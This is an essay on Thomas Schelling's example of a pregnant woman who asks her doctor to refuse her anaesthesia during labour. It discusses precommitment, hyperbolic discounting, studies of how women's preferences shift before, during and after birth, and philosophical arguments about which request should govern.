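# Schelling's woman in labour who asks to be refused anaesthesia

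## The example and where it comes from

The woman in labour who asks her doctor to refuse her anaesthesia is an example from the study of self-control. The American economist Thomas Schelling (1921–2016) opened a lecture with it in the 1980s. Schelling had become known for his work on bargaining and nuclear deterrence, for which he shared the 2005 Nobel prize in economics with Robert Aumann. He went on to write about what he called self-command, the ways people try to control what they will do later, when they expect to want something else.

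During pregnancy, a woman tells her obstetrician that she wants no anaesthesia at the birth, and that the doctor should withhold it even if she asks for it then (her earlier request). Anaesthesia here covers any drug or nerve block that relieves labour pain, including an epidural. In labour she asks for anaesthesia and keeps asking (her present request), and the doctor has the drug available.

A later instruction usually replaces an earlier one. If a diner orders fish and then changes the order to lamb, the waiter wrongs nobody by bringing lamb. But the woman's earlier request is about what to do with a later request, so a doctor who lets the later one replace it disobeys it on the only occasion for which she gave it. A doctor who follows the earlier request refuses a patient who is in pain and asking for help. Giving a small dose or waiting half an hour would partly disobey the earlier request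 and partly refuse the present one.

Even a promise to withhold the drug would not settle whether the doctor should withhold it once the woman asks for it. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982), Schelling asks whether we must keep a promise to frustrate someone later, and whether we may, if that person then releases us from it. The person who receives a promise can normally cancel it, but this woman asked in advance that her cancellation not count.

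### The text

The example comes from *Self-Command in Practice, in Policy, and in a Theory of Rational Choice* (1984), Schelling's Richard T. Ely Lecture to the American Economic Association. According to Econlib's *Thomas Schelling*, a short biography by the economist David Henderson, the lecture starts with what Schelling called an "increasingly familiar occurrence", in which women ask their obstetricians to withhold anaesthesia during delivery, even asking that no nitrous oxide be available if they change their minds.

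A woman in labour breathes nitrous oxide through a mask or mouthpiece, which she usually holds herself so that she can start and stop as she likes. With the mask beside her, she can change her mind without anyone's agreement. She can remove that choice in advance by arranging for the gas not to be there, and then nobody has to refuse her. The ethical question arises in the version where she begs for anaesthesia and the doctor must answer, which is also harder on the doctor.

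Schelling called the request an instance of "anticipatory self-command", and told his audience that it did not fit easily into a discipline concerned with rational decision and revealed preference. Revealed preference is the principle that a person's choices show what she wants. An economist who watched this woman only in labour would conclude that she wants the drug then, while one who watched her making arrangements beforehand would conclude that she wants to be without it during that same labour.

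The case does not appear in Schelling's earlier essay *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command* (1980), though it is easy to credit it to that essay. The essay contains only one remark about childbirth. Schelling's wife had their first child after two hours on sodium pentothal, and someone explained to him that the drug keeps the mother from remembering the pain but doesn't reduce it. He found it strange that the prospect of pain could not scare him once he had seen that he wouldn't remember it.

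The 1982 lecture doesn't contain the case either, and its one remark about childbirth, if anything, favours relieving the pain. Schelling had heard people worry that ready-made methods of self-control would weaken the human spirit, since struggle builds character. He granted the possibility, but said it reminded him of an argument people used to make against taking the pain out of childbirth. He seems to have had no attachment to painful birth for its own sake, and was interested in the structure of the request.

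### Wanting something different later

People's wants change all the time, and most of the changes cause no difficulty for anyone trying to help them. In 1982 Schelling carefully distinguished these changes from the kind he meant. When he decides in summer whether to book a ski holiday eight months away, he wants his winter preferences to govern, so he guesses them as best he can. His summer and winter preferences may compete if he can afford only one holiday, but he doesn't try in one season to thwart what he wants in the other. Similarly, he knows he will want to watch a film tonight, so he makes sure his hotel room has a television.

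Another traveller is just as sure that he will want to watch the film, but for that reason he asks for a room without a television. Schelling said he would even pay extra to have the set disconnected. This is what Schelling meant by conflict. By his definition, a person is in conflict if, when allowed to decide now with no chance of changing his mind later, he would choose differently from the way he knows he will choose when the time comes.

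The test sorts expectant mothers fairly well. A woman who hopes to do without an epidural but will see how it goes has left the decision to her later preference. So has a woman who expects to want one and picks a hospital that offers them round the clock. A woman who is sure she will never want anaesthesia, and then does, has forecast wrongly, but she left no instruction for that case, so the doctor can give her the drug. Schelling's woman foresees that she will want anaesthesia and arranges in advance to be refused it. A woman who says "try to talk me out of it if I ask" is somewhere in between, and it isn't obvious at what point her request stops being binding.

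Schelling described this in terms of two selves, but repeatedly qualified the description. In 1980 he wrote that people behave "as if" they had two selves, one who wants clean lungs and another who adores tobacco. When tastes change in the ordinary way, it is as if a manager stood over a succession of momentary selves and treated them even-handedly. In a conflict there is no manager, and the selves take turns in command. At least some of them have strong preferences about what happens while another is in charge. Schelling preferred not to say whether there really are two selves, though later in the 1982 lecture he admitted that the more he thought about it, the less reason he saw to exclude the literal possibility. The childbirth example does not depend on the answer, because it requires only that one woman's preferences about the same hour, held at two different times, contradict each other.

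### The pain button and the signed request

The closest case to the labour example in the 1980 essay is one Schelling himself called science fiction. A man must suffer intense pain for five minutes, after which he can stop it by banging his fist on a button. If he doesn't, the pain lasts another 25 minutes and never returns. If he does, the procedure repeats every day until he endures the full 30 minutes in one stretch. The pain is as severe as it can be while still leaving him aware of the button and able to hit it.

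A man who presses the button at the first opportunity each day has suffered 30 minutes in total by the sixth day and is no nearer the end. After a year he has suffered about 30 hours. Schelling nonetheless thought that some people, possibly most, would never get through the extra 25 minutes. He wrote that if he were the victim, a friend who could disconnect the button, leaving the pain as it was, would do so, and he would thank the friend afterwards. He hoped that he would disconnect the button himself if he got the chance during the pain, and he wrote that only his worst enemy would reconnect it.

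Even if we are certain that the friend should disconnect the button, I don't think it follows, at least without a further argument, that the obstetrician should withhold the gas. Withholding relief from the man leaves him with less pain in total, so someone who cared only about his pain would still disconnect the button. Withholding an epidural leaves the woman with more pain. In return she may have an experience she wanted or avoid a drug she didn't want, but nobody can weigh these against the pain by counting minutes. Labour also ends by itself, whichever request the doctor obeys.

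The addict in the same essay is a closer match in one respect, since he does ask somebody to refuse him. He tells a friend never to give in if he begs for a cigarette or a drink, even in tears. Schelling suggested that a more frantic plea might give the friend more reason to refuse, because it shows more clearly what a horror giving in would prolong. That is plausible for an addiction, where each dose helps to bring on the next craving, but an epidural doesn't bring on further contractions.

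In 1982 Schelling imagined a surgical patient who can escape chronic pain only by going through a period of acute pain. The surgeons cannot numb this pain enough to keep the patient from screaming at them to stop. Schelling left open whether they should let the patient change his mind, since he could not have known when he agreed how bad the pain would be, or should reason that the pain is short and life is long, and not bother to measure the pain at all.

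He was more definite about a patient who is allergic to anaesthesia. Before witnesses, this patient signs a request that the operation go ahead even if he later demands, however vehemently, that it stop. Schelling expected the surgical team to comply. He thought they would feel safe because nobody could take action against them until the operation was over and the pain had subsided, and by then the self who signed would be back in charge and grateful. He found it even easier to imagine the surgeon following the rule he proposed, "Anesthetize the tongue if you cannot anesthetize where it hurts," by telling the patient, truthfully or not, that the operation required confining his head, so that he could voice no request.

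This is a prediction about surgeons and what they could get away with. It relies on later endorsement, meaning that the patient afterwards approves of having had his protests overruled. In the same lecture, Schelling is much less confident about what such approval proves when he discusses Captain Ahab's cauterised leg. The stakes also differ from those in childbirth. The allergic patient has no anaesthetic to ask for, so he begs for the operation to end, perhaps with the wound still open, whereas the woman begs for a drug, and the birth goes on if she gets it. Schelling observed in 1982 that progress in anaesthesia had made predicaments like Ahab's uncommon. The same progress made possible the case he chose two years later, because a woman can ask to be refused anaesthesia only if it exists.

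### Ropes and doctors

Her earlier request is an attempt at self-binding, or precommitment, which means acting now to remove or obstruct an option that one expects to choose later. The standard illustration comes from Homer, in a passage that Schelling printed at the head of his 1980 essay. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He stops his companions' ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, with orders to tie him tighter if he begs to be freed. In medicine and law, a Ulysses contract is an instruction to others to carry out one's present wishes later, even if one then objects.

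In *Explaining Social Behavior*, the social theorist Jon Elster (2007) defines precommitment as affecting the external world, in ways one cannot undo instantly and without cost, to make oneself less likely to choose an earlier, smaller reward over a later, larger one. One can remove the tempting option, attach a penalty to it, add a premium to the alternative, impose a delay, or avoid the cues that set off the change of preference. A woman who has the gas taken out of the room is using the first method. The phrase "smaller reward" fits her case less well, because relief from severe pain is hardly a small reward.

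Elster's examples in that chapter include savers, dieters, gamblers and a princess in a French novel who stays away from the man she loves, but not a woman in labour. The closest example is a passage he quotes from Seneca about people who have learned that they are unreasonable when sick, and who order others not to obey them during an illness.

Schelling's 1984 lecture has its own list of tactics, beginning with handing authority to somebody else, as a drinker does by letting a friend hold the car keys. A separate entry is removing the "mischievous resources", by keeping no liquor or sleeping pills in the house. Both forms of the childbirth case are on this list. Having no gas in the room removes the resource, and telling the doctor to refuse it hands authority to the doctor.

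The difference matters because a rope works without anyone having to make a decision. Giving birth at home, a long drive from the nearest anaesthetist, is similar, because nobody present could give the woman anaesthesia even if she begged for it. In hospital, someone has to refuse her in person while she is asking. That person may pity her, fear a complaint, or come to think that she is right now and was wrong when she asked to be refused.

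Elster requires such helpers to be independent of the person who instructs them, because that person could otherwise revoke the instructions. His examples show how awkward the job is. Samuel Taylor Coleridge, trying to give up opium, hired a man to keep him out of druggists' shops by force. When the man did so, Coleridge told him that a shocking emergency had arisen, that what he had said in the past didn't matter, and that he would have good grounds to sue for assault. Mao Zedong told his staff to ignore any order he gave after taking sleeping pills. He later took some and told an aide to invite the American table tennis team to China. The aide asked whether his words counted, and Mao said they did and told the aide to be quick. Elster calls this the beginning of Chinese-American relations, so it is not obvious that the aide should have held Mao to the earlier order.

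An obstetrician is more independent than a hired man in a shop doorway, but still has to keep listening. In 1982 Schelling considered legal innovations that included contracts from which a person could not release the other party, such as one that would keep him in a cell until he had gone thirty days without smoking. Even then, he wanted someone to check why he was screaming to get out, and the authorities could stop attending only if he was screaming for cigarettes. During labour the doctor has to keep checking, because a woman who cries out may be asking for the drug she told the doctor to refuse, or she may be reporting a new pain that means something has gone wrong.

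## What women prefer before, during and after labour

Schelling assumed that a woman could foresee wanting anaesthesia in labour and still prefer beforehand to go without it. In the year his lecture appeared, Jay Christensen-Szalanski (1984), in *Discount Functions and the Measurement of Patients' Values*, reported how 18 women's preferences changed over the course of a birth. He asked them about avoiding pain and avoiding anaesthesia at five points: a month before labour, in early labour, in active labour, in transition and a month after the birth. In active labour the contractions are strong and regular and the cervix opens faster. Transition, just before the woman begins to push, is often the most painful part.

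During active labour, the women's preferences shifted towards avoiding pain. A month after the birth, they had shifted back towards avoiding anaesthesia. Each shift was significant at the 5 per cent level, meaning that if preferences had not changed, chance would produce a shift that large less than one time in twenty.

The economist George Loewenstein (1996) adds, in *Out of Control*, a paper on how pain, hunger and craving affect decisions, that the women made a non-binding decision about anaesthesia during pregnancy, and a majority wanted to do without it. Most of these women changed their minds, but only after labour had begun and they were in pain. Women who had given birth before also changed their minds, so the reversal can't be put down to inexperience of childbirth.

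The women's preferences a month before labour best predicted their preferences a month after it. Their preferences during active labour and transition showed no relation to the later ones. A doctor trying to predict what a patient will prefer a month after labour would therefore do better to rely on what she said in pregnancy than on what she says in labour. With only 18 women, though, a correlation has to reach about 0.47 to pass the usual significance test, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one. Also, a woman who once again prefers to avoid anaesthesia has not said that a doctor should have refused it to her, which later endorsement would require.

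### Discounting

Christensen-Szalanski explained this preference reversal, a change in which of two outcomes a person prefers as the moment of choice approaches, by discounting. To discount an outcome is to value it less because it is further off. On this account the pain need not teach the woman anything or alter what she cares about, since relief simply gets closer. But this can change her ranking only if her discounting has the right shape. Under hyperbolic discounting, value falls steeply over the first hours of delay and gently after that. A simple version is:

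value = amount ÷ (1 + delay in hours)

To illustrate the reversal with made-up numbers, suppose that relief is worth 60 to a woman when her pain peaks, and that having avoided anaesthesia is worth 100 to her six hours later, after the birth.

| Hours before the peak | Value of relief | Value of having avoided anaesthesia |
|---|---|---|
| 720 (a month) | 0.083 | 0.138 |
| 12 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| 8 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
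| 0 | 60 | 14.3 |

A month before the peak, relief is 720 hours away and the other outcome is 726 hours away. The six-hour difference hardly matters at that distance, so she prefers the outcome with the larger value before discounting and tells her doctor that she wants no anaesthesia. At the peak, she can have relief at once, while the six-hour wait divides the value of the other outcome by seven. Her preference reverses eight hours before the peak, although neither outcome has itself become better or worse.

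Exponential discounting, the standard assumption in economics, produces no such reversal, because each hour of delay reduces value by the same proportion. George Ainslie, in *Hyperbolic discounting versus conditioning and framing*, writes this as the immediate value multiplied by δ once for each unit of delay, where δ is one minus the discount rate. If the woman discounts by 5 per cent an hour, having avoided anaesthesia is worth 73.5 to her at the peak, and relief is worth 60. Twelve hours earlier, the values are 39.7 and 32.4. Both are smaller by the same factor, so she still prefers to avoid anaesthesia, as she would a month ahead. If she discounts by more than about 8 per cent an hour, she prefers relief both at the peak and during pregnancy.

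Researchers can easily produce preference reversals in the laboratory. In *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward*, 34 of 36 people switched from a larger, later reward to a smaller, earlier one as both came nearer. Ainslie (1992), in *Commitment Passage*, describes pigeons that nearly always took a small amount of food at once over a larger amount a few seconds later. When he let them peck in advance to make the small reward unavailable, some learned to do so regularly. Rats in another experiment learned to press a bar that committed them to a smaller, earlier electric shock in place of a larger, later one, which is roughly the same trade as in Schelling's pain button. So self-binding does not require much reflection, at least when the stakes are a little food or a few seconds of pain.

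Predicting when a reversal will happen is harder. *In Search of the Preference Reversal Zone* reports that earlier tests had not supported the hyperbolic model's predictions about timing, but those tests had not accounted for people discounting large and small rewards at different rates. There is also some doubt about whether the model applies to health outcomes. In *Health and Time*, Monica Ortendahl (1996) reads the childbirth result as showing steeper discounting over short delays than over long ones, and contrasts it with a 1988 study in which Rose and Weeks found the same discount rate for health one year and ten years away. However, that study compared delays of years, so it is weak evidence about changes of mind within a few hours.

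A bigger gap in the explanation is that it doesn't account for women returning to their original preference after the birth. The formula values only outcomes that are still to come, and a month later the labour is in the past. One could add the assumption that past events also lose weight with distance. The 60 and the 100 would then both be remote again, and the 100 would outweigh the 60. But evidence about how people discount the future doesn't support this second assumption.

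### Pain, information and memory

Loewenstein argued that the timing counted against discounting altogether, because if nearness were responsible, at least some women should have reversed their preference before labour began, and none did. This objection is fair, but two things weaken it. In the example above, the switch comes eight hours before the peak, when many women would already be in labour. A pregnant woman also seldom knows that she is a day away from labour, so she can't respond to how near it is. Her preferences might therefore change suddenly once contractions started, even if discounting were the only cause.

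His own explanation is that pain is a bodily state which, like hunger or craving, draws attention to whatever would relieve it and makes everything else seem less valuable. A person in enough pain will give up almost any amount of other goods for a little relief. People who are not in pain give future pain little weight. Part of his evidence comes from Walter Mischel's experiments, in which children could have a better treat if they waited for it. The children found waiting harder when either treat was in front of them, even the better one. If discounting were the only cause, seeing the better treat should have made waiting easier.

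Loewenstein's theory implies that the woman should find it easy to commit herself in advance to going without relief, because she gives little weight to pain she doesn't yet feel. But he also holds that people underestimate how strongly states such as pain will sway them, and someone who expects to keep her resolve sees no need to bind herself. Most women who hope to avoid anaesthesia would therefore not ask anyone to refuse it to them. Schelling's woman is unusual because she correctly predicts that she will beg for it, though she may still have no real sense of how much labour will hurt.

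An observer with no theory might say that she learns in labour how bad the pain is and changes her decision, as anyone would. Information can change what patients want. In *Impact of Structured Preoperative Counseling on Anaesthesia Preference in Elective Cesarean Delivery*, 53 per cent of 200 women preferred spinal to general anaesthesia for a planned caesarean before a counselling session, and 88.5 per cent did afterwards. They were choosing between two kinds of anaesthesia, and labour pain did not influence their choice.

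If information explained the whole reversal in labour, experienced mothers should have reversed less than first-time mothers, and a woman who had learned how bad the pain was should still have known it a month later. Loewenstein concluded from the experienced mothers' reversals that experience does little to help people appreciate future pain. Other evidence suggests that experience does affect preferences. Among women recruited from prenatal classes for *Exploring Women's Preferences for Labor Epidural Analgesia*, those who had given birth most often were among the keenest to have an epidural. *Women's Preferences for Aspects of Labor Management*, which inferred preferences from choices between hypothetical packages of care, also found signs that a recent labour influences what pain relief women want.

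Perhaps the women did learn something and then forgot it. Fading memory could explain why preferences shift back after labour, though not why they shift during it. Loewenstein reports that about half the studies of women's memory of labour pain find accurate recall or slight exaggeration, while the other half find that women remember less pain than they felt. He also cites a survey by the psychologist Stephen Morley about memories of painful events in general, in which 41 per cent of people had no recall of the sensation and nobody could re-experience it. A woman may therefore remember that her labour was agonising without being able to recall the sensation that made her beg for anaesthesia.

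The evidence about the first day after birth is better. Carvalho, Hilton and colleagues (2014), in *Prospective longitudinal cohort questionnaire assessment of labouring women's preference*, questioned 40 healthy women before active labour and again within 24 hours of delivery. In each question, the women chose between milder pain for longer and stronger pain for a shorter time, with intensity multiplied by duration the same for both. Four hours at three out of ten, for instance, would equal two hours at six. The women preferred the milder, longer pain both times, and more strongly after delivery (p = 0.03).

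So a day after giving birth, these women were, if anything, more averse to intense pain than before, whereas the women in Christensen-Szalanski's study had returned to roughly their old preferences after a month. Both results could hold if women forget the pain in the intervening weeks. But the women in the two studies answered different questions, and a woman could, without contradiction, dislike intense pain more than ever and still be glad she avoided a drug.

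Researchers could test these explanations against each other in labours induced on a known date. They could ask women what they want a day, twelve hours and six hours before the expected peak, while nothing hurts yet. If nearness is responsible, some women should change their minds before the pain starts. If the bodily state is responsible, they should keep to their choice until it hurts and waver again soon after an epidural takes effect, even with the birth still ahead. If they change their minds because they have learned something, they should go on saying, once comfortable and for months afterwards, that they would choose the epidural again. If memory restores the old preference, that preference should return gradually, and mostly in women who now recall less pain than they reported at the time.

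### Plans and epidurals

Later studies have followed what women actually do, and their results are less dramatic than those from 1984. *Exploring Labor Analgesia as an Alternative to Caesarean Section* cites a study in which the share of women willing to have an epidural rose from 27.9 per cent before contractions began to 48.2 per cent. This is a large rise, as expected, but if no woman changed the other way, only about 28 per cent of those who had been unwilling changed their minds. In *Exploring Women's Preferences for Labor Epidural Analgesia*, what women said they wanted in pregnancy did not predict whether they had an epidural, although earlier research had found that it did. A mismatch between plan and outcome need not mean that a woman changed her mind, since labour can go too fast for an epidural, or the anaesthetist may be busy.

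The women closest to Schelling's example are those who plan a birth without drugs and then ask for them. *Maternal Satisfaction and Pain Control in Women Electing Natural Childbirth* (Kannan, Jamison and Datta, 2001) compared 24 such women with 23 who had the same plan and kept to it. Those who asked for an epidural reported significantly less pain during labour, but 88 per cent of them were less satisfied with the birth.

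The comparison can't show that these women would have been happier if a doctor had refused them epidurals. Nobody assigned the women to their groups, and the ones who asked for an epidural may well have had harder births. Kannan and colleagues mention longer labour, worse pain than expected, worry about the baby and a sense of having failed as possible reasons for the dissatisfaction. A refusal might have spared a woman the sense of failure, but it would have done nothing about a long labour, and she would have had more pain. There is also evidence that waiting for relief lowers satisfaction. *Intrapartum Analgesia*, a study of how women's preferences have changed over a decade, lists delay in providing an epidural and the intensity of the pain among the things that affect satisfaction with pain control.

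Epidurals also became more common after Christensen-Szalanski questioned his 18 women. According to CBS News' *Moms Want Less Labor Pain*, the use of epidurals and other regional anaesthesia in large American hospitals rose from 22 per cent in 1981 to 66 per cent in 1997. Most women in the early 1980s did without an epidural. A woman who plans to do without one in a hospital where most women have one has probably thought about it harder. Her preference may hold up better in labour, or she may feel worse about giving it up, but Christensen-Szalanski's sample is too old and too small to show which.

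No study here tested what happens when a doctor refuses pain relief to a woman who asks for it, and it is hard to see how anyone could run a proper trial. *Should intrathecal narcotics be used as a sole labor analgesic?* (2002) tried only to assign women at random to one of two methods of pain relief, but most had already decided what they wanted and were reluctant to leave it to chance. After six weeks, the researchers began letting women who refused random assignment choose their method. Women would presumably be even less willing to let chance decide whether they got any relief at all.

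Some women ask for anaesthesia too late. One mother in the CBS News story had decided against it in her first labour and kept to that decision until it was too late to change her mind. When the reporter met her, she was two weeks from having her third child and planned to have anaesthesia.

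## Arguments over which request should govern

Several considerations favour following a pregnant woman's request that her doctor refuse her anaesthesia during labour. She is calm when she makes it, has had months to think, and correctly predicts that she will beg for the drug. She has probably wanted to avoid it for most of the pregnancy and will want it for only a few hours. If she resembles the women Christensen-Szalanski questioned, she will hold her original view again a month after the birth.

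Her request during labour also has a claim to govern, because she is the one in pain and now knows what this labour is like, which she could only guess at in pregnancy. She may also be reasoning perfectly well. *Women in Labor* (1989), a paper on informed consent, objects to hospitals asking women to sign very general consent forms before admission, because women in labour are not generally incompetent. A doctor can't easily dismiss a patient who, between contractions, follows an explanation of an epidural's risks and asks a sensible question about it.

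In a footnote to his 1982 lecture, Schelling reports Jon Elster's proposal for deciding which of two such selves is authentic. Typically one self plans ahead and arranges to limit what the other can do, while the other, when in command, attends only to the present episode. Elster bases the decision on this difference. The pregnant woman easily passes this test, because she has thought about the woman in labour and made arrangements against her, while the woman in labour just wants the pain to stop.

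People can plan skilfully for bad ends. Schelling worried in the same lecture that if the law enforced vows, the wrong self might make one first, and Mr Hyde might oblige Dr Jekyll to keep a supply of the potion. Elster's test would count this as evidence that Hyde is the authentic self. The test also gives odd results for the woman in labour. Suppose she expects her doctor to refuse and quietly sends her partner to find another anaesthetist. She is now planning against her earlier self, and it would be strange if this entitled her to relief when begging did not.

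### Ahab's leg

Schelling opened the 1982 lecture with a scene from an early sound film of *Moby Dick*, which he had first seen at twelve. Captain Ahab lies in his bunk after the whale has taken his leg, and the ship's blacksmith comes in with a red-hot iron to cauterise the stump. Ahab begs him not to, and three seamen hold him down. When the story resumes, he bears them no grudge.

Ahab was not delirious, and he knew the medical consequences of leaving the wound alone. Schelling thought it was hard to claim that, until the iron touched him, Ahab understood the stakes less well than the audience did. Yet nobody doubts that the sailors did what they had to do.

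At first Schelling considered this an easy case, because in Ahab's place he would have thanked the men afterwards. Then he began to wonder whether his thanks would prove them right. If you hurt somebody else so that he may live, his gratitude doesn't show that you did right. Schelling also suspected his own opinion because he could give it without fear, since nobody was about to burn him. If somebody were, he would plead as Ahab did, and then nobody would trust him to know his own interests.

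Schelling imagined waiting for the hot iron, with Ahab waiting in the next room. He wondered whether the people ignoring his own pleas would ask his advice about Ahab. He also imagined recovering, thanking the people who had burned him, and then hearing that his other leg was infected and needed the same treatment. He might want to withdraw his thanks, in case they thought he was asking for more.

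These doubts also apply to childbirth. The woman before labour and the woman after it agree, but neither is in pain, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A month after the birth, she is like Schelling in his imagined case when he has recovered but hasn't yet heard about his other leg. A more revealing question would be whether she would want the doctor to refuse her again if she were going back into labour tonight. Even then she might answer bravely, because she would know it wasn't going to happen.

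The woman in labour knows more about the pain than she did beforehand, but this does not necessarily make her a better judge of whether she should have anaesthesia. The pain may keep her from considering anything else she cares about.

Her case differs from Ahab's in two large ways. First, the doctor can say he is following her orders, but the sailors could not say they were following Ahab's, because in Schelling's account he never asked anyone beforehand to hold him down. Second, Ahab's life depended on the iron, whereas a woman's life does not usually depend on her doctor refusing her an epidural. Much of people's confidence that the sailors were right to hold Ahab down surely comes from this second difference. If the iron would only have given him a neater scar, few would say that they should have done it, however grateful he was later.

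### Approval afterwards

Chwang (2009) argues in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent* that consent given after an intervention can justify it, much as prior consent can. But he distinguishes consent from gratitude. In an example he takes from Donald VanDeVeer, a gang knocks you out and you miss a plane that later explodes. You are glad you missed it, but you still think the gang did wrong, and you may want compensation. To consent afterwards, you would have to give up your claim against them.

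A woman could likewise be glad that she gave birth without drugs but furious that the doctor ignored her for six hours. Or she could regret not having the epidural but not blame the doctor for doing as she had asked. On Chwang's view, her attitude to the refusal is what counts.

Peter Gardner, one of the critics Chwang answers, pointed out that people see their past through rose-tinted spectacles and dismiss sufferings that are over. Chwang replies that people see their future that way too, and nobody concludes that consent in advance is worthless. He allows that a person's attitude should perhaps count for more at times when she has more of the facts in mind. But his reply also weakens the woman's earlier request to be refused anaesthesia. If she doesn't yet know what the pain is like a month before the birth, and has forgotten it a month after, then she knows most about it during labour,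 when she asks for the drug.

The doctor's decision may also affect what the woman later approves of. If she gets through labour without anaesthesia, she may be proud of it partly because it is what happened. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, argues that "you'll be glad I did it" has limits as a justification for decisions that people make for others. She is especially interested in decisions that may change who the other person becomes, and a first birth might well do that.

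### Fairness between two selves

Schelling came to suspect that looking for the authentic self was the wrong approach. He described a patient who pleads at night to die and says at midday that he is relieved nobody listened. The night-time self may be in agony that the daytime self soon forgets, or in a gloom that will lift at dawn. Both selves might be authentic, like conjoined twins who live or die together but don't share pain. The problem would then be how to deal fairly with two selves who need opposite things.

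Being fair to both selves would be easier if anyone could compare what each stands to gain. Most economists believe there is no way to test whether one person gets more out of a meal or a warm room than another. Schelling tentatively concluded that he could no more weigh an hour of his own extreme pain against the rest of his life than he could make the comparison for two other people. People still make such decisions because they have to, as when they give a spare concert ticket to the friend who seems keener on music. In Ahab's case, Schelling thought he was simply taking sides. Facing no pain himself, he sided with the Ahab who wanted to live. When he tried to weigh the pain, he felt himself giving in to it, so he gave up the comparison for Ahab's sake.

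A doctor also has to take sides, and may have private reasons for the choice. Schelling admitted that he wanted other people to control themselves partly for his own comfort. A doctor might give the epidural to avoid listening to the woman scream, or refuse it out of admiration for unmedicated birth or reluctance to wake the anaesthetist.

If the two selves were separate people, fairness would seem to favour the woman in labour, because it isn't decent to make one person spend hours in severe pain so that others can enjoy the result. But the woman who suffers is also the one who may be glad afterwards, and people often accept a bad day for the sake of something they value for years. How far this answers her complaint depends on how literally one takes the idea of two selves.

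How one describes the choice also matters. Schelling found that when he presented a strong wish to live and a strong wish to die as equals, each held at a different time, people sided with the wish to live. But one could describe some actual patients as preferring death and having a horror of dying. Dying then looks like Ahab's cautery, a brief ordeal followed by permanent relief. One could say of the woman in labour that she wanted no drug in March and wants one in April, or that she wants a birth without drugs and dreads the pain. The second description of the same facts makes her earlier request sound like her real wish.

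### When to distrust a change of mind

Which request should govern may depend on why she changes her mind. In Verbeek's *Rational Self-Commitment* (2007), Ulysses has to pass a bar called the Sirens on his way home from work. He decides to go straight home, although he knows he will prefer the bar when his friends call out to him. Verbeek argues that this decision gives Ulysses a reason to keep walking, because he has grounds to distrust the judgment he will make as he passes the bar. He should reconsider only if he learns something new, and he already expected to want a beer.

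Mark, on the other hand, is a precocious 11-year-old who finds girls "totally yucky" but expects to become infatuated with them, because he has seen it happen to slightly older boys. Verbeek thinks Mark shouldn't resolve now to avoid girls, because he has no reason to think his judgment will get worse. What is good for him will change as he gets older. An earlier decision, then, deserves weight if the person had reason to distrust her later judgment, but not if only her values were going to change.

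Labour has something in common with both cases. Like Ulysses, the woman expects to change her mind for a few hours and then probably change it back, whereas Mark is unlikely to go back to finding girls yucky. Severe pain may also leave little room for other concerns. But relief really is worth more to a person in pain, just as dinner is worth more to a hungry one, so she isn't mistaken about the drug when she wants it. Any mistake she makes must be in how little she cares at that moment about what she would give up.

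It is unclear how often women in labour make this mistake. *Can women in labor give informed consent to epidural analgesia?*, a review of 20 studies of decisions about epidurals, found too little evidence to say whether women in labour can consent to one.

The philosopher Govert den Hartogh, whose work Verbeek discusses, offers a version of the test that a doctor could more easily use. He compares an earlier decision to medical advice. A patient takes antibiotics on her doctor's word because the doctor is better placed to judge, but she would stop deferring to a doctor who prescribed huge quantities of cocaine for a cold. Similarly, an earlier decision loses its authority once the person is fairly sure that she won't make a last-minute mistake, or when she learns something that would have changed the decision. If the woman says only that it hurts and she wants the drug, her earlier request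 keeps its authority, because she foresaw this. The request may lose its authority if her labour has lasted thirty hours and she had planned for ten, or if she learns that she refused the epidural because of a risk it doesn't carry.

But this argument is about what she has reason to do, and it doesn't settle what other people may do to her. It would be irrational for Ulysses to go into the bar, but we would need a further argument to show that the barman may turn him away.

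### The right to change one's mind

People on both sides can appeal to autonomy, the right to run one's own life. Jennifer Radden (1994), in *Second thoughts*, considers when people may revoke decisions about their own futures. As the philosopher Zak Kopeikin summarises her view, the freedom to bind oneself is a central expression of autonomy, but so is changing one's mind. If so, the woman exercises her autonomy in making each request, and the doctor cannot choose between them by appealing to respect for autonomy alone. But according to Kopeikin, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that a competent person's present autonomy overrides her earlier autonomy.

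Dougherty (2013), in *Fickle consent*, defends a similar ranking without relying on autonomy, since he thinks people govern their own lives whether they follow an earlier decision or a present one. In his main example, Alfred arranges for a friend to pierce his ear and changes his mind on the day. The friend knows that Alfred always loses his nerve and will say later that it would have been fine to go ahead. Piercing his ear would still be wrong. Dougherty explains this by the advantages of a rule that present refusal defeats past consent. The rule lets people correct their mistakes, and others can find out what someone wants by asking, without reconstructing an old conversation. Someone who wants a firmer commitment can still promise to pay a penalty for backing out.

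Alfred's case is a problem for arguments that rely on later endorsement, because his friend is not permitted to go ahead even if he is sure Alfred will endorse it later. But Alfred is refusing something that another person would do to his body, whereas the woman in labour is asking for an epidural. If her present wishes govern, the doctor may give it to her despite her earlier refusal. An argument that the doctor must give it also needs the ordinary duty to relieve a patient's pain.

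Dougherty's rule applies only to people in a suitable state of mind. He thinks it plausible that a surgeon may carry on when a patient who agreed to an operation without anaesthetic is overcome by pain and fear and asks the surgeon to stop. Labour pain might disqualify the woman's request for anaesthesia in the same way, but it would then also disqualify the same request from a woman who had made no plan, and nobody thinks that her doctor should ignore her. A defender of the earlier request could reply that the second woman's doctor doesn't need to rely on her judgment, because relief is plainly good for her and she has never asked to go without it. This reply is coherent, but it means treating what many women say in labour as little more than a symptom.

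Philosophers disagree even about people who are in no distress. Andy Egan imagined "Subtle Sirens", whose song leaves Odysseus calm and rational but makes him want to stay and listen. Dougherty thinks that by keeping him tied up, the sailors would be holding a rational man against his will. He reports that the audience at a philosophy conference voted 27 to 10 that they could keep him tied. The earlier request may therefore have support even if the woman in labour reasons well. However, Odysseus would be giving up his return to his wife and son, a much greater loss than giving up a birth without drugs.

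*The Ulysses contract in obstetrics* accepts that labour can reduce a woman's ability to make and communicate decisions, and that a birth plan can be a form of Ulysses contract which staff should respect. But it concludes that her choices in labour, when they are clear, should override the ones she made beforehand.

### Which self's welfare?

Economists face a similar question when they judge which policy leaves a person better off. Many use the preferences of the first self, who plans before any temptation arrives. Caliendo and Findley (2014), in *Commitment and Welfare*, report the objection that this arbitrarily subjects later selves to the first self's preferences. Under a stricter standard, the multiself Pareto criterion, a commitment is an improvement only if every self, judging from its own point in time, prefers it to what would happen without it.

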